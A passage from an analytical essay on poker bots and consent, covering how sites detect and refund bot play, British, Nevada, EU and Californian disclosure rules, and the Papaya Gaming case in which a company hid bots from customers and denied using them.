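PokerStars also bans datamining (collecting hand histories by watching games without playing) and any tool that works from a central database of player profiles. Under rules like these, Ana's consent doesn't cover an opponent who has bought a record of her past hands, because she joined a game in which nobody may use such a record.

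### Enforcement

Sites look for bots by comparing an account's behavior over thousands of hands with human behavior. According to European Business Magazine, software flags suspicious accounts, and staff, some of them former professional players, review each one before any ban. Because this evidence takes so many hands to collect, a bot has usually been winning money for some time by the time the site bans it.

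Operators publish some of their results. The figures below come from European Business Magazine, UKNIP's *Will AI Help or Hurt Poker Players*, Coinspeaker's *CoinPoker bane jogador RTA ‘LazyAss’ por golpe* and Mullan's *QQPK Poker Bot Claims* (2026).

| Operator and date | Accounts closed | Money for affected players | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 888poker, 2023 | 161, for bots or real-time assistance | $362,893 to 4,068 players | UKNIP |
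| PartyPoker, 2024 | 291, for fraud | $71,771 | UKNIP |
| CoinPoker, November 2025 | 1, for real-time assistance | $10,000 to 59 players | Coinspeaker |
| Unnamed operator, January 2026 | 98, linked to a bot farm | $156,446 | European Business Magazine |
| QQPK, October 2026 | 724, for automated play and other serious violations | $300,000 promised | Mullan |

The January 2026 case began when Martin Zamani exposed a bot farm, a business that runs many bots at once, in a social media post that drew more than 724,000 views. Within hours, the poker site's operator identified and banned the 98 accounts. European Business Magazine, which credits the trade magazine Card Player for the sum, treats this as a sign that platforms can act fast, though in this case an outsider had to supply the evidence.

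*WPT Global Poker Bot Controversy* (Brzozowski, 2025) describes how a forum user called bob19123 spent four months identifying more than 130 suspected bot accounts on WPT Global and sending evidence to the site's security team. WPT Global eventually banned many of the accounts and confiscated their funds. It paid him about $3.85 per bot, or roughly $500 in all, and did not reimburse his own losses. He went public after months without answers about how many accounts the site had banned and when it would pay refunds. A representative then confirmed the bans and said refunds typically take three months or more. In an interview for *An Inside Look on How WPT Global and A5 Labs Ensure Game Integrity*, WPT Global had classed bots and real-time assistance as cheating that directly harms other players, unlike policy violations such as using a VPN. It also declined to publish some information because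 other operators share its pool of players.

Some bots belong to businesses. In September 2024, Bloomberg reported that Bot Farm Corporation, a Siberian group founded by Russian students, offered bots for use on several platforms. UKNIP, which summarises the investigation, adds that GGPoker blocked tens of thousands of accounts and confiscated millions of dollars in 2023 and 2024. *Fedor Holz Says WSOP Bans Are Coming for Online Poker Cheaters* reports that GGPoker, with help from the training-software company GTO Wizard, also closed 31 accounts for breaking its fair play rules.

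These totals show that sites enforce their bans, but not how many bots they miss. PokerStars, for example, claims that it detects 95 per cent of cases before any player complains. If a site has 100 bots and catches 40 of them, 38 before a complaint, it can truthfully claim the same rate even though it missed the other 60.

In October 2026, outsiders tried to count the bots on QQPK, a new site that mostly serves Asian markets under a licence from Anjouan in the Comoros. Users of the forum Two Plus Two went through about 4.18 million of its hand histories and flagged 2,587 suspicious accounts. An anonymous analyst then examined three months of QQPK tournaments, totalling 24 million player-hands (one player's part in one hand). The analyst attributed about 17.5 million of them to some 12,000 bots and published 11,469 account names so that others could check. The same filters found no matches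 in a similarly sized set of PokerStars tournaments, and very loose filters matched only three players, all apparently ordinary. Mullan stresses that nobody has independently verified the figures.

The comparison with PokerStars is good evidence that the filters don't flag ordinary people. It is weaker evidence that every flagged account is a bot, since some peculiarity of QQPK's tournaments or software might produce similar patterns. It also doesn't show that PokerStars is free of bots, since the site may have bots of another kind. But QQPK has not denied that there were bots, and it had closed only 724 accounts when the analyst named about sixteen times as many.

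Such counts may become harder to make. On 15 October 2026, GGPoker required customers to close all third-party poker software before opening its own program, as Patrickson reports in *GGPoker Third-Party Software Ban*. The ban includes trackers, which record the hands a customer plays, and Americas Cardroom (2026) says its network is considering a similar ban. GGPoker had a serious reason, because attackers had recently hidden malware in poker tools. But if players can't keep records easily, they depend more on the operator to tell them whether its rule against bots is working.

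### What a ban does to consent

One could argue that a ban on bots gives players very little information. It doesn't guarantee that their opponents are all human, just as a speed limit doesn't guarantee that nobody is speeding. On this view, the owner of a bot breaks a rule but doesn't deceive anybody.

But the owner is also a customer. If he plays on GGPoker, he has accepted the same terms as Dev, including the requirement to make every decision himself. When he takes a seat, the other players are entitled to assume that he is following those terms, and he knows they will. He helped create their mistake by accepting the terms and joining the table, so his silence continues a pretence he began, rather than merely leaving their mistake uncorrected. In Pearson's terms, this is definitional deception, like that of her drugged runner.

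Suppose Ben leaves a bot playing under his name, and its bluff makes Dev fold a winning hand. If Ben had made the bluff himself, Dev would have no complaint. Dev has waived his right not to be misled about cards, but only for players who follow the terms they all accepted. Ben broke those terms by using a bot, so the waiver doesn't cover him.

If the bot wins the next pot with the best hand, without misleading anyone about its cards, Ben has no better claim to that money than if it had won by bluffing. Dev agreed to lose to better cards as part of the same game in which he agreed to be bluffed. The deception about the game therefore undermines his consent to the whole session, even if the bot never bluffs.

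Awareness-first and duty-first theories agree about this case. Dev doesn't know a fact that would have made him leave, and Ben clearly had a duty to the other players because he accepted it in writing. Ben also can't claim that he didn't know whether they would mind.

Carla doesn't mind playing software, so on the deal-breaker view her consent is valid even on a site that bans bots. She still has a complaint, because Ben broke a promise that everyone at the table could rely on. She may not care, but it is up to her whether to overlook it. A ban protects people like Carla as well as people like Dev, without requiring them to prove what they would have done if they had known they were playing software.

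Whether a site's operator is deceiving its customers depends on what it knows. An operator that bans bots and tries to remove them has told customers the truth about its rules, even if it doesn't catch every bot. It would be deceiving them if it kept advertising the ban while knowing that most of its players were bots. The forum users who investigated QQPK said they were not claiming to have proof that the operator was involved.

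### The objection that everyone knows about bots

The owner of a bot might argue that he fools nobody, because anyone who plays online knows that some opponents may be software, and a person who knows this and plays anyway has accepted it. He could point to Card Player's favourable review of ACR, which gives the site nine out of ten for security but lists "Bots have been found on the network" among its drawbacks. He could also point to Zamani's post, which hundreds of thousands of people have seen.

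Players probably don't know enough to give valid consent. Many suspect that there are bots, but a player at QQPK in October 2026 could have heard that there were 724 or about 12,000. An amateur at an open table can roughly judge how good a strange opponent might be, but she can't judge how likely she is to meet a bot if the operator and its critics differ by a factor of sixteen. According to European Business Magazine, players start by assuming that their opponents are human. A player can assume this about a particular opponent while believing that there are bots somewhere on the site.

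Many people separately suspecting something does not make it common knowledge. Ben can take Ana's presence as permission to bluff because each knows that the other knows about bluffing. The owner of a bot has no such reason to assume permission, and his secrecy suggests that he doesn't believe he has it, since he could tell the other players about the bot if he thought they had accepted it. Even if he says he is hiding it only from the site's security team, the other players are among the people most likely to report him, as bob19123 did.

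Ben's bluffs can work even if he announces how often he bluffs. But if a bot's owner announced that a bot was playing, the site would close his account. The bot can stay in the game only if its owner hides that it is a bot, which he has no right to do.

Suppose the objection is right about the facts, and every player knows that one seat in fifty belongs to a bot. Ana reckons that this costs her $5 an evening and decides to play anyway. She has knowingly taken a risk, but she hasn't consented to being deceived by a bot, just as a shopkeeper who sets her prices expecting to lose 1 per cent of her stock to thieves hasn't given them permission to steal.

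Ana expects both bluffs and bots and budgets for both, but she consents only to bluffs, because the terms she accepted make her bear losses from bluffing but not from bots. If she discovers that Ben was bluffing, he keeps the money and she can only resolve to call more often. If she discovers that he was running a bot, she can report him, and the site may confiscate his balance and pay her some of it. She may still have to bear losses from bots that nobody catches, although she never agreed to.

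Strudler's account of risk doesn't depend on consent, but it still doesn't give the bot's owner a better defence. On that account, bluffing the puritan Paolo is excusable because the other players shouldn't have to change their game to suit him. On a site that bans bots, the owner is the one who wants everyone else to put up with a different game, so if anyone has to give way, he does.

A rule lapses when the people it protects know that others are breaking it and go along with them. If the members of a weekly poker game have openly ignored a rule for years, a newcomer can't reasonably complain that somebody broke it. The strongest form of the objection is that QQPK's ban may have lapsed in the same way, since on the analyst's figures bots played nearly three times as many hands there as people did. But forum users who comb through millions of hands and ask for an independent security review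 are not going along with the bots. A customer who had read the analysis and was content to play against whatever turned up would, like Carla, have agreed to play bots, but her agreement wouldn't bind anyone else at the table.

Other kinds of cheating make it easier to see that players can know about a risk without consenting to it. In September 2026, a cybersecurity expert exposed attackers who had used remote-access software to look at their opponents' screens, allegedly targeting around 30 high-stakes players. *Superuser Scandal* (Richards, 2026) reports that one professional, Ignacio Moron, believes he lost between $100,000 and $200,000 to an account under the name Paul Gregg, including $60,000 in 15 minutes. One site reportedly banned the account, confiscated $100,000 and refunded the players it had cheated. The network that includes ACR reviewed about 200,000 of the account's hands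 and found no evidence of such cheating in its own games, but closed the account anyway. High-stakes professionals know that cheats exist, and some must have worried about this very trick, but that does not mean they agreed to let an opponent see their cards.

Players who know that some opponents use bots or look at hidden cards have not given permission for either, because they still rely on the rules against both. Using a bot does less harm, perhaps much less, since the software has no access to hidden cards and may even play badly.

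### When a human follows software

Suppose Ben plays the game himself with a solver open beside it. He bluffs on the solver's recommendation, and Ana folds. Whether she has played against an AI depends on why we are asking.

Ben is certainly responsible for the bluff. He clearly intends Ana to misjudge his cards, whereas there is doubt about intention when a program plays alone. But if Ben follows every recommendation, Ana is up against the solver's skill. His bets would be the same if he let the solver run by itself. Dev, who plays because he likes outwitting people, would have little reason to prefer Ben to a bot, since Ben isn't doing the thinking.

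Most cases probably involve a mix of human and software play. According to Coinspeaker, CoinPoker's evidence against the player LazyAss was that someone ran a simulation of the hand in progress every time he used his extra thinking time. The player complained on Reddit that the site had confiscated his money unjustly. If the evidence is right, software helped him with decisions he found hard, and he may have played the rest of his hands unaided. He would then be somewhere between a human opponent and an AI, and there is no natural point between the two at which a player becomes an AI.

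GGPoker's terms require Ben to make each decision himself, so he breaks them whether the solver makes all of his decisions or one in twenty. Ana can therefore say that he isn't playing the game she agreed to without first settling what counts as an AI.

The exact place of this line may be a matter of convention, but the players agreed to it. Serious players now study with solvers, some of which cost as little as $30, and UKNIP reports that Doug Polk credited a training program with helping him win $1.2 million from Daniel Negreanu. If Ben has memorised the solver's answer for this exact situation, he makes the same bluff without breaking any rule. Exams have a similar rule. A candidate may spend months learning from a textbook but may not open it during the exam, even though the answer can be word for word the same either way. Remembering the material is part of what the exam tests, and recalling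 the right play under pressure is similarly part of poker.

When the rules are unclear, it is also unclear what players have consented to. At the final table of the main event of the 2024 World Series of Poker, a live tournament, Jonathan Tamayo consulted coaches who were using a laptop. His opponents could reasonably have disagreed about whether they had accepted this kind of help, because nobody had told them clearly where preparation ended and assistance during play began. After the controversy, the organisers rewrote their policies, which now forbid charts, apps, artificial intelligence and any other electronic assistance that could give a player an advantage.

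### What a refund gives back

When a site confiscates a bot's winnings and returns them to the other players, it treats the bot's owner as never having had a right to the money. That fits the view that the other players' consent was invalid. However, the site usually can't undo the hands. If the bot's raise made Ana fold and Dev then won the pot, Dev has the money Ana might have won, so the site can't recover it from the bot's balance.

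According to European Business Magazine, operators reconstruct the hand histories, calculate the expected losses that the bots caused and repay the people who faced them. Expected loss is what a player would lose on average, leaving out luck. Suppose a bot wins an average of $5 from a typical customer every 100 hands, and Dev and Carla each play 1,000 hands against it. Dev has bad cards and loses $400, while Carla has good ones and wins $200. Both have an expected loss of $50, so this method would repay them the same amount.

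| | Result against the bot | Refund of expected loss | Refund of actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | −$400 | $50 | $400 |
| Carla | +$200 | $50 | $0 |

Refunding expected losses compensates players for the bot's advantage, so it addresses unfairness. If the bot played no better than the average customer, the expected loss would be zero and nobody would receive anything. But Dev objects that he never agreed to play the bot, and on that view its owner has no right to any of the $400, however well the bot plays. Refunding actual losses therefore fits a failure of consent better. CoinPoker announced that it had shared out the money "based on hands played & amounts lost", which seems to combine the two methods.

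Refunds of actual losses are harder to fund. The bot in the example is only $200 ahead, because it lost $200 of Dev's money to Carla. The site could reclaim her winnings, but that would be unfair because she did nothing wrong. Otherwise, Dev gets back only half of what he lost unless the operator pays the rest. The bot's owner may also have withdrawn the money before being caught. When this happened to 888poker in 2023, the company paid $250,000 itself, according to UKNIP, so an operator can refund more than what is left in the banned accounts.

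The amounts are often small. The 888poker refund averaged about $89 per player and CoinPoker's about $169, though an average may hide a few people who lost heavily. Players also lost the rake, the site's fee, on pots that included bots, and the site keeps that fee if it refunds only the money confiscated from the bots. In a tournament, a bot that finishes one place above Dev can deprive him of a prize without winning a chip from him, and nobody can say with confidence where he would have finished without the bot.

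A refund three months later doesn't give Dev the evening of poker against people that he wanted, and it doesn't turn his earlier agreement into consent to play a bot. He gets the refund only if somebody identifies the bot. Mazur's *Poker Bots* charts the profits that his own program made in two-player games on PokerStars in September 2008, its last full month before the site closed his account. Patrickson writes that Mazur had by then been running it for nearly two years.

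## Britain's rule that poker bots must be announced

A bot on GGPoker or PokerStars can stay in the game only if its owner hides it, but British rules leave room for software to play openly if the site tells its customers. The rule, RTS 16, is in the Gambling Commission's *Remote gambling and software technical standards (RTS)* (2021), and a site that breaks these standards breaches its licence. RTS 16 applies to peer-to-peer gambling, such as poker, in which customers bet against each other rather than the house. The Commission was asking licensed sites about bots by October 2015, according to its *Commission reviewing peer-to-peer poker* (2015), and revised rules on third-party software took effect two years later.

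### The three clauses

Clause 16A deals with software that customers use. If a customer may be playing against another customer's bot, or against a person helped by software, the site should make information available saying so. If its terms forbid such software, the site should also explain how to report someone suspected of using it. Under the Gambling Commission's guidance, the site can put this information in game descriptions, rules, terms and conditions or help pages. The guidance also says the site should warn anyone thinking of using a bot that other customers may be able to exploit it, which is a real risk if the bot's play is far from balanced.

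Clause 16B requires the site to make clear whether it permits third-party software and, if so, which types. This information must appear in at least the terms and the players' guide, though the site can describe the software's key features instead of giving a list. A site that prohibits some types must also take measures intended to deter, prevent and detect them. The clause sets no detection rate, so a site can comply and still miss most of its bots. RTS 11, a separate standard on cheating, requires operators to monitor how well their policies work.

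Clause 16C covers house bots, the programs that an operator enters in its own games. The operator must display easily accessible information that clearly tells customers it uses them. Under the guidance, the notice should appear on the home page and in the game description, help or how-to-play pages. On a phone, a link to further information is enough.

So an operator must give more prominent notice of its own bots than of customers' bots. That seems right, because the operator knows about its own bots but may only suspect the others, and because it sets the terms of the game and collects the rake. But none of the three clauses requires a label on the bot's seat. The Gambling Commission evidently thinks that people can agree to play against software if the site gives them general notice of it.

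### A warning or a term of the game

Suppose two sites both display the sentence "Some of your opponents may be software." One site bans bots and gives a link for reporting them, while the other runs its own bots.

On the first site, the sentence is only a warning. Ana doesn't permit bots by reading it, just as the shopkeeper doesn't permit theft by budgeting for it. On the second site, the sentence describes the game on offer. If Ana reads it and plays, she has accepted software as an opponent, and its bluffs don't wrong her any more than Ben's do.

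A notice under 16A therefore creates consent only if the site permits bots, and Ana needs the information in 16B to know whether it does.

Some customers never read the notice. The stated aim of RTS 16 is to make customers aware that they may be playing software, but 16A requires only that the information be available. Suppose Dev plays for a year on a site that permits bots and never opens the help pages. On an awareness-first theory, the notice does nothing to make his consent valid. On a duty-first theory, his consent may be valid, because the site made the required information available and he didn't look. That depends on whether the site owed him more than the regulator requires. Bots are a deal-breaker for many customers, so the notice probably belongs somewhere more visible than a help page. The home-page notice in 16C leaves much less room for this dispute.

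### One notice and five opponents

Now suppose Ana has read a 16C notice on the home page. She joins a table with six seats, and her five opponents have nicknames but no labels. The notice is true whether software holds none of those seats or all of them. If the site's bots take seats at random, her chances are as follows:

| Share of the site's seats held by software | Chance that at least one of her opponents is software | Chance that all five are |
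|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | practically nil |
| 10% | 41% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 33% |

Ana has at least agreed to let software bluff her. Not knowing which opponents are software doesn't by itself invalidate her consent, just as the aliases didn't invalidate the consent of the professionals who played Pluribus. Volunteers in a drug trial similarly agree to take either the drug or a placebo without knowing which they will get.

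But those volunteers normally know the odds, and Ana doesn't. She might reasonably take the notice to mean that a few bots fill empty seats late at night. If bots hold 80 per cent of the seats, this isn't the sort of game she had in mind, and on the deal-breaker view her consent is invalid if she would have refused to play had she known. The operator knows the figure, and if it keeps the notice vague to avoid driving customers away, it can't fairly say that they accepted playing against that many bots.

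The notice also doesn't tell players how well the bot plays. For a casino game such as a slot machine, RTS 3 requires the site to give either the house edge, the percentage of stakes it returns to players or the probability of winning. For peer-to-peer games that depend on skill or on what other people do, the Gambling Commission accepts a description of how the game works and how winners are determined. This is reasonable when every opponent is a customer, since nobody can calculate Ana's chances against strangers, but much less reasonable for a house bot, because the operator can look up the bot's results. Suppose its bots win an average of £6 from each customer per 100 hands. That money goes to the company that runs the game, on top of the rake, so it works much like a house edge, but RTS 16 doesn't require the site to publish it.

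A general notice can therefore be enough for valid consent, but "we use software" is a poor one. A better notice would include roughly how many seats the software holds and how much it wins.

### What a label would add

With a notice that gives figures, Dev could still decide only whether to use the site at all. He may put up with a few bots rather than give up poker, which is consent, though grudging. With a label on each house bot, he could choose a table without any and leave if one joined. His freedom to leave would then be more useful to him, because he would know when he had a reason to use it.

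Ana has less interest in avoiding software, but a label would let her try to trick it, as the professionals tried to trick Pluribus. Customers could also count the labelled seats, pool their results and compare the pooled results with what the operator had told them.

Operators object that customers might avoid labelled seats, which would defeat the purpose of using bots to fill tables. But if many people leave when they can see the bots, the opponent's nature was a material fact for them, and that is a reason to tell them. A better objection is that if a house bot plays badly, the quickest customers would use the label to find it, and the operator would lose money to them until it withdrew the bot. However, labelling a bot with a balanced strategy would lose the operator little in play, just as Ben can announce how often he bluffs and still make the same profit. An operator that needs to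 hide its bot's seat probably has a bot that plays badly, or one that departs from balanced play to exploit customers' habits and so becomes exploitable itself.

A site can't label bots that customers run in secret if it hasn't found them. This is a good reason for general notice under 16A, but it doesn't apply to 16C, because an operator always knows where its own bots are playing.

### House-paid players in Nevada

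Casinos had a version of this problem long before poker moved online. A card room with too few players loses customers, so it may pay people to sit down and play. The Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 23, Card Games* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of paid player. A shill is an employee who plays with the house's money to start a game or keep it going. A proposition player receives a fixed sum from the house but plays with his own money, keeping his winnings and bearing his losses. A house bot is much closer to a shill, since the operator provides its stake and keeps its winnings.

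Nevada allows both shills and proposition players, but the card room must display a sign, legible from every table, saying that the regulations allow them and that management will identify them on request. Everyone gets this general notice, and anyone who cares can find out about a particular opponent. This suits the deal-breaker view, because Dev can ask and Carla needn't bother. It would be a nuisance for Dev to ask again whenever someone new sits down, but a poker site could let him check with a click.

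The regulation, whose main provisions date from 1979, also limits the number of house-paid players and how they play. A game may include at most two proposition players and at most four house-paid players of both kinds combined. If the same cap applied to house bots, at least one of Ana's five opponents would always be a real customer.

Shills may not collude with anyone to the disadvantage of other players. The Nevada Gaming Commission also says that shills may not "check and raise". To check is to decline to bet without folding, and a player with a strong hand may check to look weak, then raise when an opponent bets. The wording could mean that shills must never do this, or only that they must not do it together with others. If the first reading is right, someone who plays for the house has less freedom to deceive than a customer. This would be a reasonable response to the doubt about whether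 fair play covers the house.

RTS 16 contains no cap on house bots, no duty to identify one on request and no specific rule against their cooperating. The last omission matters online because two programs on the same company's computers can share information about their cards without leaving any trace a customer could see, while two shills at a table would have to signal in front of everyone. Even an honest operator would struggle to prove that its bots don't share information. RTS 11, the general standard on collusion, refers to collusion by players, and its examples concern customers.

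### The European Union's AI Act

General laws on disclosing AI go further than RTS 16 in some ways, though legislators mostly had chatbots in mind. Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how it interprets the article. They aren't binding, but the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that they are meant to shape enforcement by national authorities.

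A bot that bets but never speaks appears to fall under the article. The European Commission defines interaction as a two-way exchange of information or actions with a conversational or responsive character. When Ana bets, the bot raises and she has to respond, they are exchanging actions. Simple automation that doesn't count as AI is exempt, so a crude bot that follows a fixed list of rules might not be covered, even though Ana couldn't tell the difference.

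Article 50(1) puts the duty on providers, including a poker company that builds a house bot and puts it into service under its own name. Ben, who buys a bot and runs it, generally isn't a provider. The duty falls on whoever made his bot, and a bot farm whose product works only in secret is unlikely to comply.

Providers needn't tell people what is already obvious to someone reasonably well informed and observant. In its guidelines, the European Commission reads this exception narrowly, citing the example of computer-controlled characters in a single-player video game, where nobody else could be taking part. A poker table is nearly the opposite, since customers go there to play each other. The Commission also rejects the argument that everyone knows about bots, because people may know in general that AI systems exist without recognising the one in front of them.

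A notice that would satisfy 16A could easily fail this test. The European Commission considers disclosure insufficient if it appears only in terms and conditions, or if it amounts to "Services on this website use AI". A home-page notice about poker bots under 16C is more specific. But under the guidelines, people should know the artificial nature of "the interacting counterpart" no later than the first interaction, and Ana can't learn from a home page whether the player in seat three is a bot. A label would be the safer way to comply. The guidelines discuss AI agents mainly in connection with tasks such as bookings and purchases, but if a poker bot counts as one, it should also disclose whom it acts for. Ana would then learn that the player in seat three plays for the house, as she could in Nevada by asking.

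The Act exempts systems that researchers develop and use solely for science, though ethical standards for research still apply. One of the European Commission's examples is an experiment on whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation, which wouldn't work if researchers announced the AI.

### California's bot statute

California's law is older and narrower. *Business and Professions Code section 17941* makes it unlawful to use a bot to communicate or interact with someone online with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. It applies only if the bot's user also aims to deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a commercial purchase or sale or to influence a vote. A user who clearly and conspicuously discloses the bot is not liable.

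A bot isn't exempt from the statute just because it bets without chatting, since the definition of a bot covers an account's actions as well as its posts, according to the summary in LegiList's *AB 410* (2025). The required purpose is harder to establish. Ben's bot hides what it is in order to win pots, and Ana doesn't buy anything when she folds. A house bot comes closer, since the operator may hide it to keep customers paying rake, which is the price of a service. But a bet contains no message about that service, and at most misleads her about the bot's cards. The statute therefore probably doesn't cover a silent bot of either kind, though it might well cover a house bot that typed "all real players here, come and join" in the chat.

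AB 410, a bill to widen the law, would have removed the difficulty. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025), it would have required bots to disclose their identity before interacting with anyone and to answer truthfully when asked about it. LegiList records the bill as in committee from 29 August 2025. California has since approved a separate law on customer service chatbots. The official summary in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) still describes the older prohibition as a ban on misleading people to encourage a purchase or sale.

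### Asking whether an opponent is a bot

Nevada's regulation, the European guidelines and the failed Californian bill all give weight to a direct question. The European Commission says that providers must design AI systems to disclose what they are whenever somebody asks. Poker might seem different because players lie to each other at the table. If Ben tells Ana that he has two aces when he has nothing, she can hardly complain.

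But falsely claiming to be human is a different sort of lie. Ben's claim about his aces is a move in the hand, and Ana knows not to rely on it. If she asks whether seat three is a bot so that she can decide whether to stay, she is asking what kind of game she is in. Her agreement to bluffing doesn't cover a false answer, because that answer deceives her about the game itself. The only exception is a game that makes the opponent's identity part of the contest. If the players have all agreed to guess which of them is a machine, a machine that claims to be human is bluffing.

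A bot that only bets can't tell this lie, because it doesn't reply when Ana types her question into the chat. Many people who are busy with their cards don't reply either, so she learns nothing from the silence. The operator therefore has to answer her, either with a label or by replying for the bot.

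## Papaya Gaming's hidden bots

Papaya Gaming is an Israeli company that runs cash tournaments of solitaire, bingo and similar games on phones. Customers asked Papaya whether they were playing against bots, and it told them more than 200 times that it used none. But it entered bots in its own tournaments from 2019 until at least November 2023. Skillz, an American competitor, sued Papaya for false advertising in March 2024.

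Most of the evidence comes from the opinions of the trial judge, Denise Cote. In *Skillz Platform Inc. v. Papaya Gaming, Ltd*, Cote (2025) refused to end the case before trial. At that stage a judge has to view disputed facts in the light most favourable to the side opposing the request, here Skillz, but Papaya did not dispute that it had used bots. A jury found Papaya liable in April 2026. Cote issued two more rulings in July, and the law professor Rebecca Tushnet quotes them at length in *false advertising in online games leads to over $700 million award*.

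### Bots that filled seats and bots that fixed ranks

In Solitaire Cash, one of Papaya's games, several customers pay an entry fee, each plays the same deck alone, and the best scores win prizes. Customers therefore see an opponent only as a name and a score, which Papaya could supply without a program that plays solitaire. Cote held in July that the bots were essentially scores assigned by Papaya's algorithms and "were not artificially intelligent players". Papaya gave the bots usernames and profiles to make them look like customers.

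Papaya called some of its bots liquidity bots. Liquidity means having enough customers to fill a tournament, which is hard for a new company, especially at three in the morning. The bots took the empty places, so a tournament for 20 could consist of one customer and 19 bots, as the law firm DWO explains in *Skillz v. Papaya*. The customer learned her result quickly and could pay to enter another tournament.

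Papaya used tailored bots to fix the rank at which a particular customer would finish. It could do this only by controlling every other score, so the customer was the only person in the tournament. To make Dev finish fourth out of ten, for example, Papaya needed three scores above his and six below, however well he played. Papaya could give a win to someone on a losing streak to keep him playing. According to Mondaq's *Skill-Based Gaming Companies Face Growing False Advertising Scrutiny*, internal documents showed that the company also put successful players into tailored sessions to make sure they lost.

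Tailored bots played in more than 630 million of the 2.6 billion tournaments that Papaya hosted from 2021 to 2024, or about a quarter. More than half of Papaya's roughly 11 million human players in that period entered at least one tournament designed to make them lose, and more than 7.3 million entered at least one designed to make them win. Bots of either kind appeared in about 90 per cent of cash tournaments in early 2021 and in roughly half just before Papaya stopped using them.

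Papaya advertised that it had awarded $6.7 billion in prizes, but it had paid customers only about $2 billion. It had recorded the rest as winnings for bots. Papaya didn't keep $4.7 billion, since the bots paid no entry fees and most of their prizes weren't backed by real money. But anyone who relied on the advertised figure to judge how much people were winning would have been badly misled.

### How Papaya concealed the bots

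Papaya instructed its customer service staff to refer any complaint that mentioned "bot" or "AI" to management. When one customer demanded a direct answer, executives decided to say that the platform had "real players" and to blame customers for Papaya's own bots, citing "rare cases where players use automated systems". They also changed the bots' performance to make the profiles look more human. One employee wrote that the bots should win by margins "smaller and less obvious to our players". Papaya also had a policy of removing posts in its Facebook group that mentioned bots.

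A witness for Papaya called the denials "an unfortunate mistake" by its customer support contractor. But Papaya's executives invoked their right to remain silent when Skillz's lawyers questioned them, and Cote concluded after the trial that the executives had directed the company to deny using bots.

Papaya argued that American advertising law imposes no general duty to tell customers about bots. According to DWO, the court held that this was irrelevant because Papaya had made false statements about how its games worked. A duty-first theorist can give the same reply about consent, without deciding whether an operator must volunteer the information, because any plausible list of duties includes a duty not to lie to a customer who asks.

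Papaya also cannot defend its deception as part of adversarial play, because bluffing is not part of a solitaire tournament's rules. All of its deception was about the game itself rather than through play within it.

### The $719 million judgment

The jury awarded Skillz $420 million in damages, about two thirds of what it had asked for. Jurors also advised Cote on disgorgement, which makes a wrongdoer give up the profit from the wrong. Regulatory Oversight's *When Skill-Based Isn't* (2026) explains that a plaintiff may choose disgorgement instead of damages. In July Cote replaced the $420 million with $719 million in disgorgement, along with about $10.1 million in legal fees. She refused to double the profits or triple the damages.

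The $719 million is a rough estimate of what Papaya gained. An economist hired by Skillz calculated that Skillz had spent 2.1 times as much as Papaya to acquire each paying user at a similar stage of growth, and attributed the whole difference to bots. Papaya objected that it might have had better software, marketing or loyalty programmes, but the jury accepted the estimate in full. The award is for Papaya's harm to a competitor, so the money goes to Skillz and not to people like Dev, unlike the poker sites' refunds, which go to players.

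Papaya says it will appeal, though reports conflict on whether it has done so. PocketGamer.biz's *US court restricts Papaya Gaming from moving assets outside the country* (2026) says that Papaya has appealed without posting a bond to secure the debt. But in *תרנגולת שמטילה ביצי זהב*, a Hebrew newspaper report from 17 November, Nitzan Shafir (2026) wrote that the company still intended to appeal.

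Papaya has asked an Israeli court to let it repay its creditors over several years. An American bankruptcy court has barred it from moving money out of its American accounts, except for certain routine payments. Mobilegamer.biz's *US court blocks Papaya from moving money out of the US* (2026) reports that the bankruptcy court found Papaya had moved more than $70 million to Israel before the trial without telling Cote's court.

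### Whether it matters that the opponent was an AI

These bots were only scores, so if a Papaya customer asks "Was I playing an AI?", the literal answer is no. That answer wouldn't reassure her, because she probably wants to know whether she was in a real contest and whether the company stood to gain if she lost.

Those facts need not depend on whether the opponent is a person or software. Suppose a company keeps an archive of scores that real customers made with the same deck. After Dev finishes, it picks nine that beat his. All his opponents are people, but he cannot win. Suppose another company has a program play the deck at a fixed strength before Dev starts. It pays the program's entry fee into the prize fund and gives any prize the program wins to charity. Dev's opponent is software, but he can beat it by playing better, and the company gains nothing if he loses. Dev, who likes outwitting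 people, might be unhappy with both companies, but most people who pay to compete would surely prefer the second.

A tournament against tailored bots was not a contest. The bots also show how little comparable capability guarantees. Papaya promised to match customers with opponents of similar skill, and a bot that won by a small margin would have looked like a well-matched opponent, even though it had no skill to compare. The highest score still won every tailored tournament, so a customer could know the rules perfectly without knowing that she hadn't entered a real contest.

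Papaya's expert concluded that skill mattered more than chance in its tournaments, with or without bots. That could be true on average over 2.6 billion tournaments, but it doesn't address the objection of a player in one of the 630 million with a fixed result. If Papaya also steered successful players towards losses, as the internal documents suggest, their skill counted against them.

The company's stake is easiest to see with numbers. Papaya's founder and chief executive, Oriel Bachar, told the Israeli newspaper Globes that it takes a commission of 15 to 20 per cent (Globes' *Papaya founder fights for the future of his gaming empire*). Suppose ten people each pay $10, the winner gets $85 and the company keeps $15. It keeps the same $15 whoever wins. Now suppose Dev is the only person in the tournament and the company decides whether he wins. Over 20 such tournaments, its result depends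 entirely on that decision:

| Dev's wins in 20 tournaments | Dev pays | Dev receives | Company gains or loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200 | $0 | +$200 |
| 1 | $200 | $85 | +$115 |
| 2 | $200 | $170 | +$30 |
| 4 | $200 | $340 | −$140 |

Dev could expect two wins against nine people as good as he is, and the company's ordinary commission on his fees is $30. If he wins only once, the company makes nearly four times as much.

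Papaya told customers that it had "no vested interest" in who won. It defended this claim by saying that it made less money in tournaments with bots, because bots pay no entry fees. Bachar puts the total loss at $40 million. Papaya may well have been generous, as in the last row of the table, but a company that chooses to lose $140 to Dev is still choosing how much he wins. The loss may also have been a good investment. Tushnet, in *claims about game provider’s bot use in “fair” and “skill-based” games*, asks whether people took home more money because of the bots or simply played more games.

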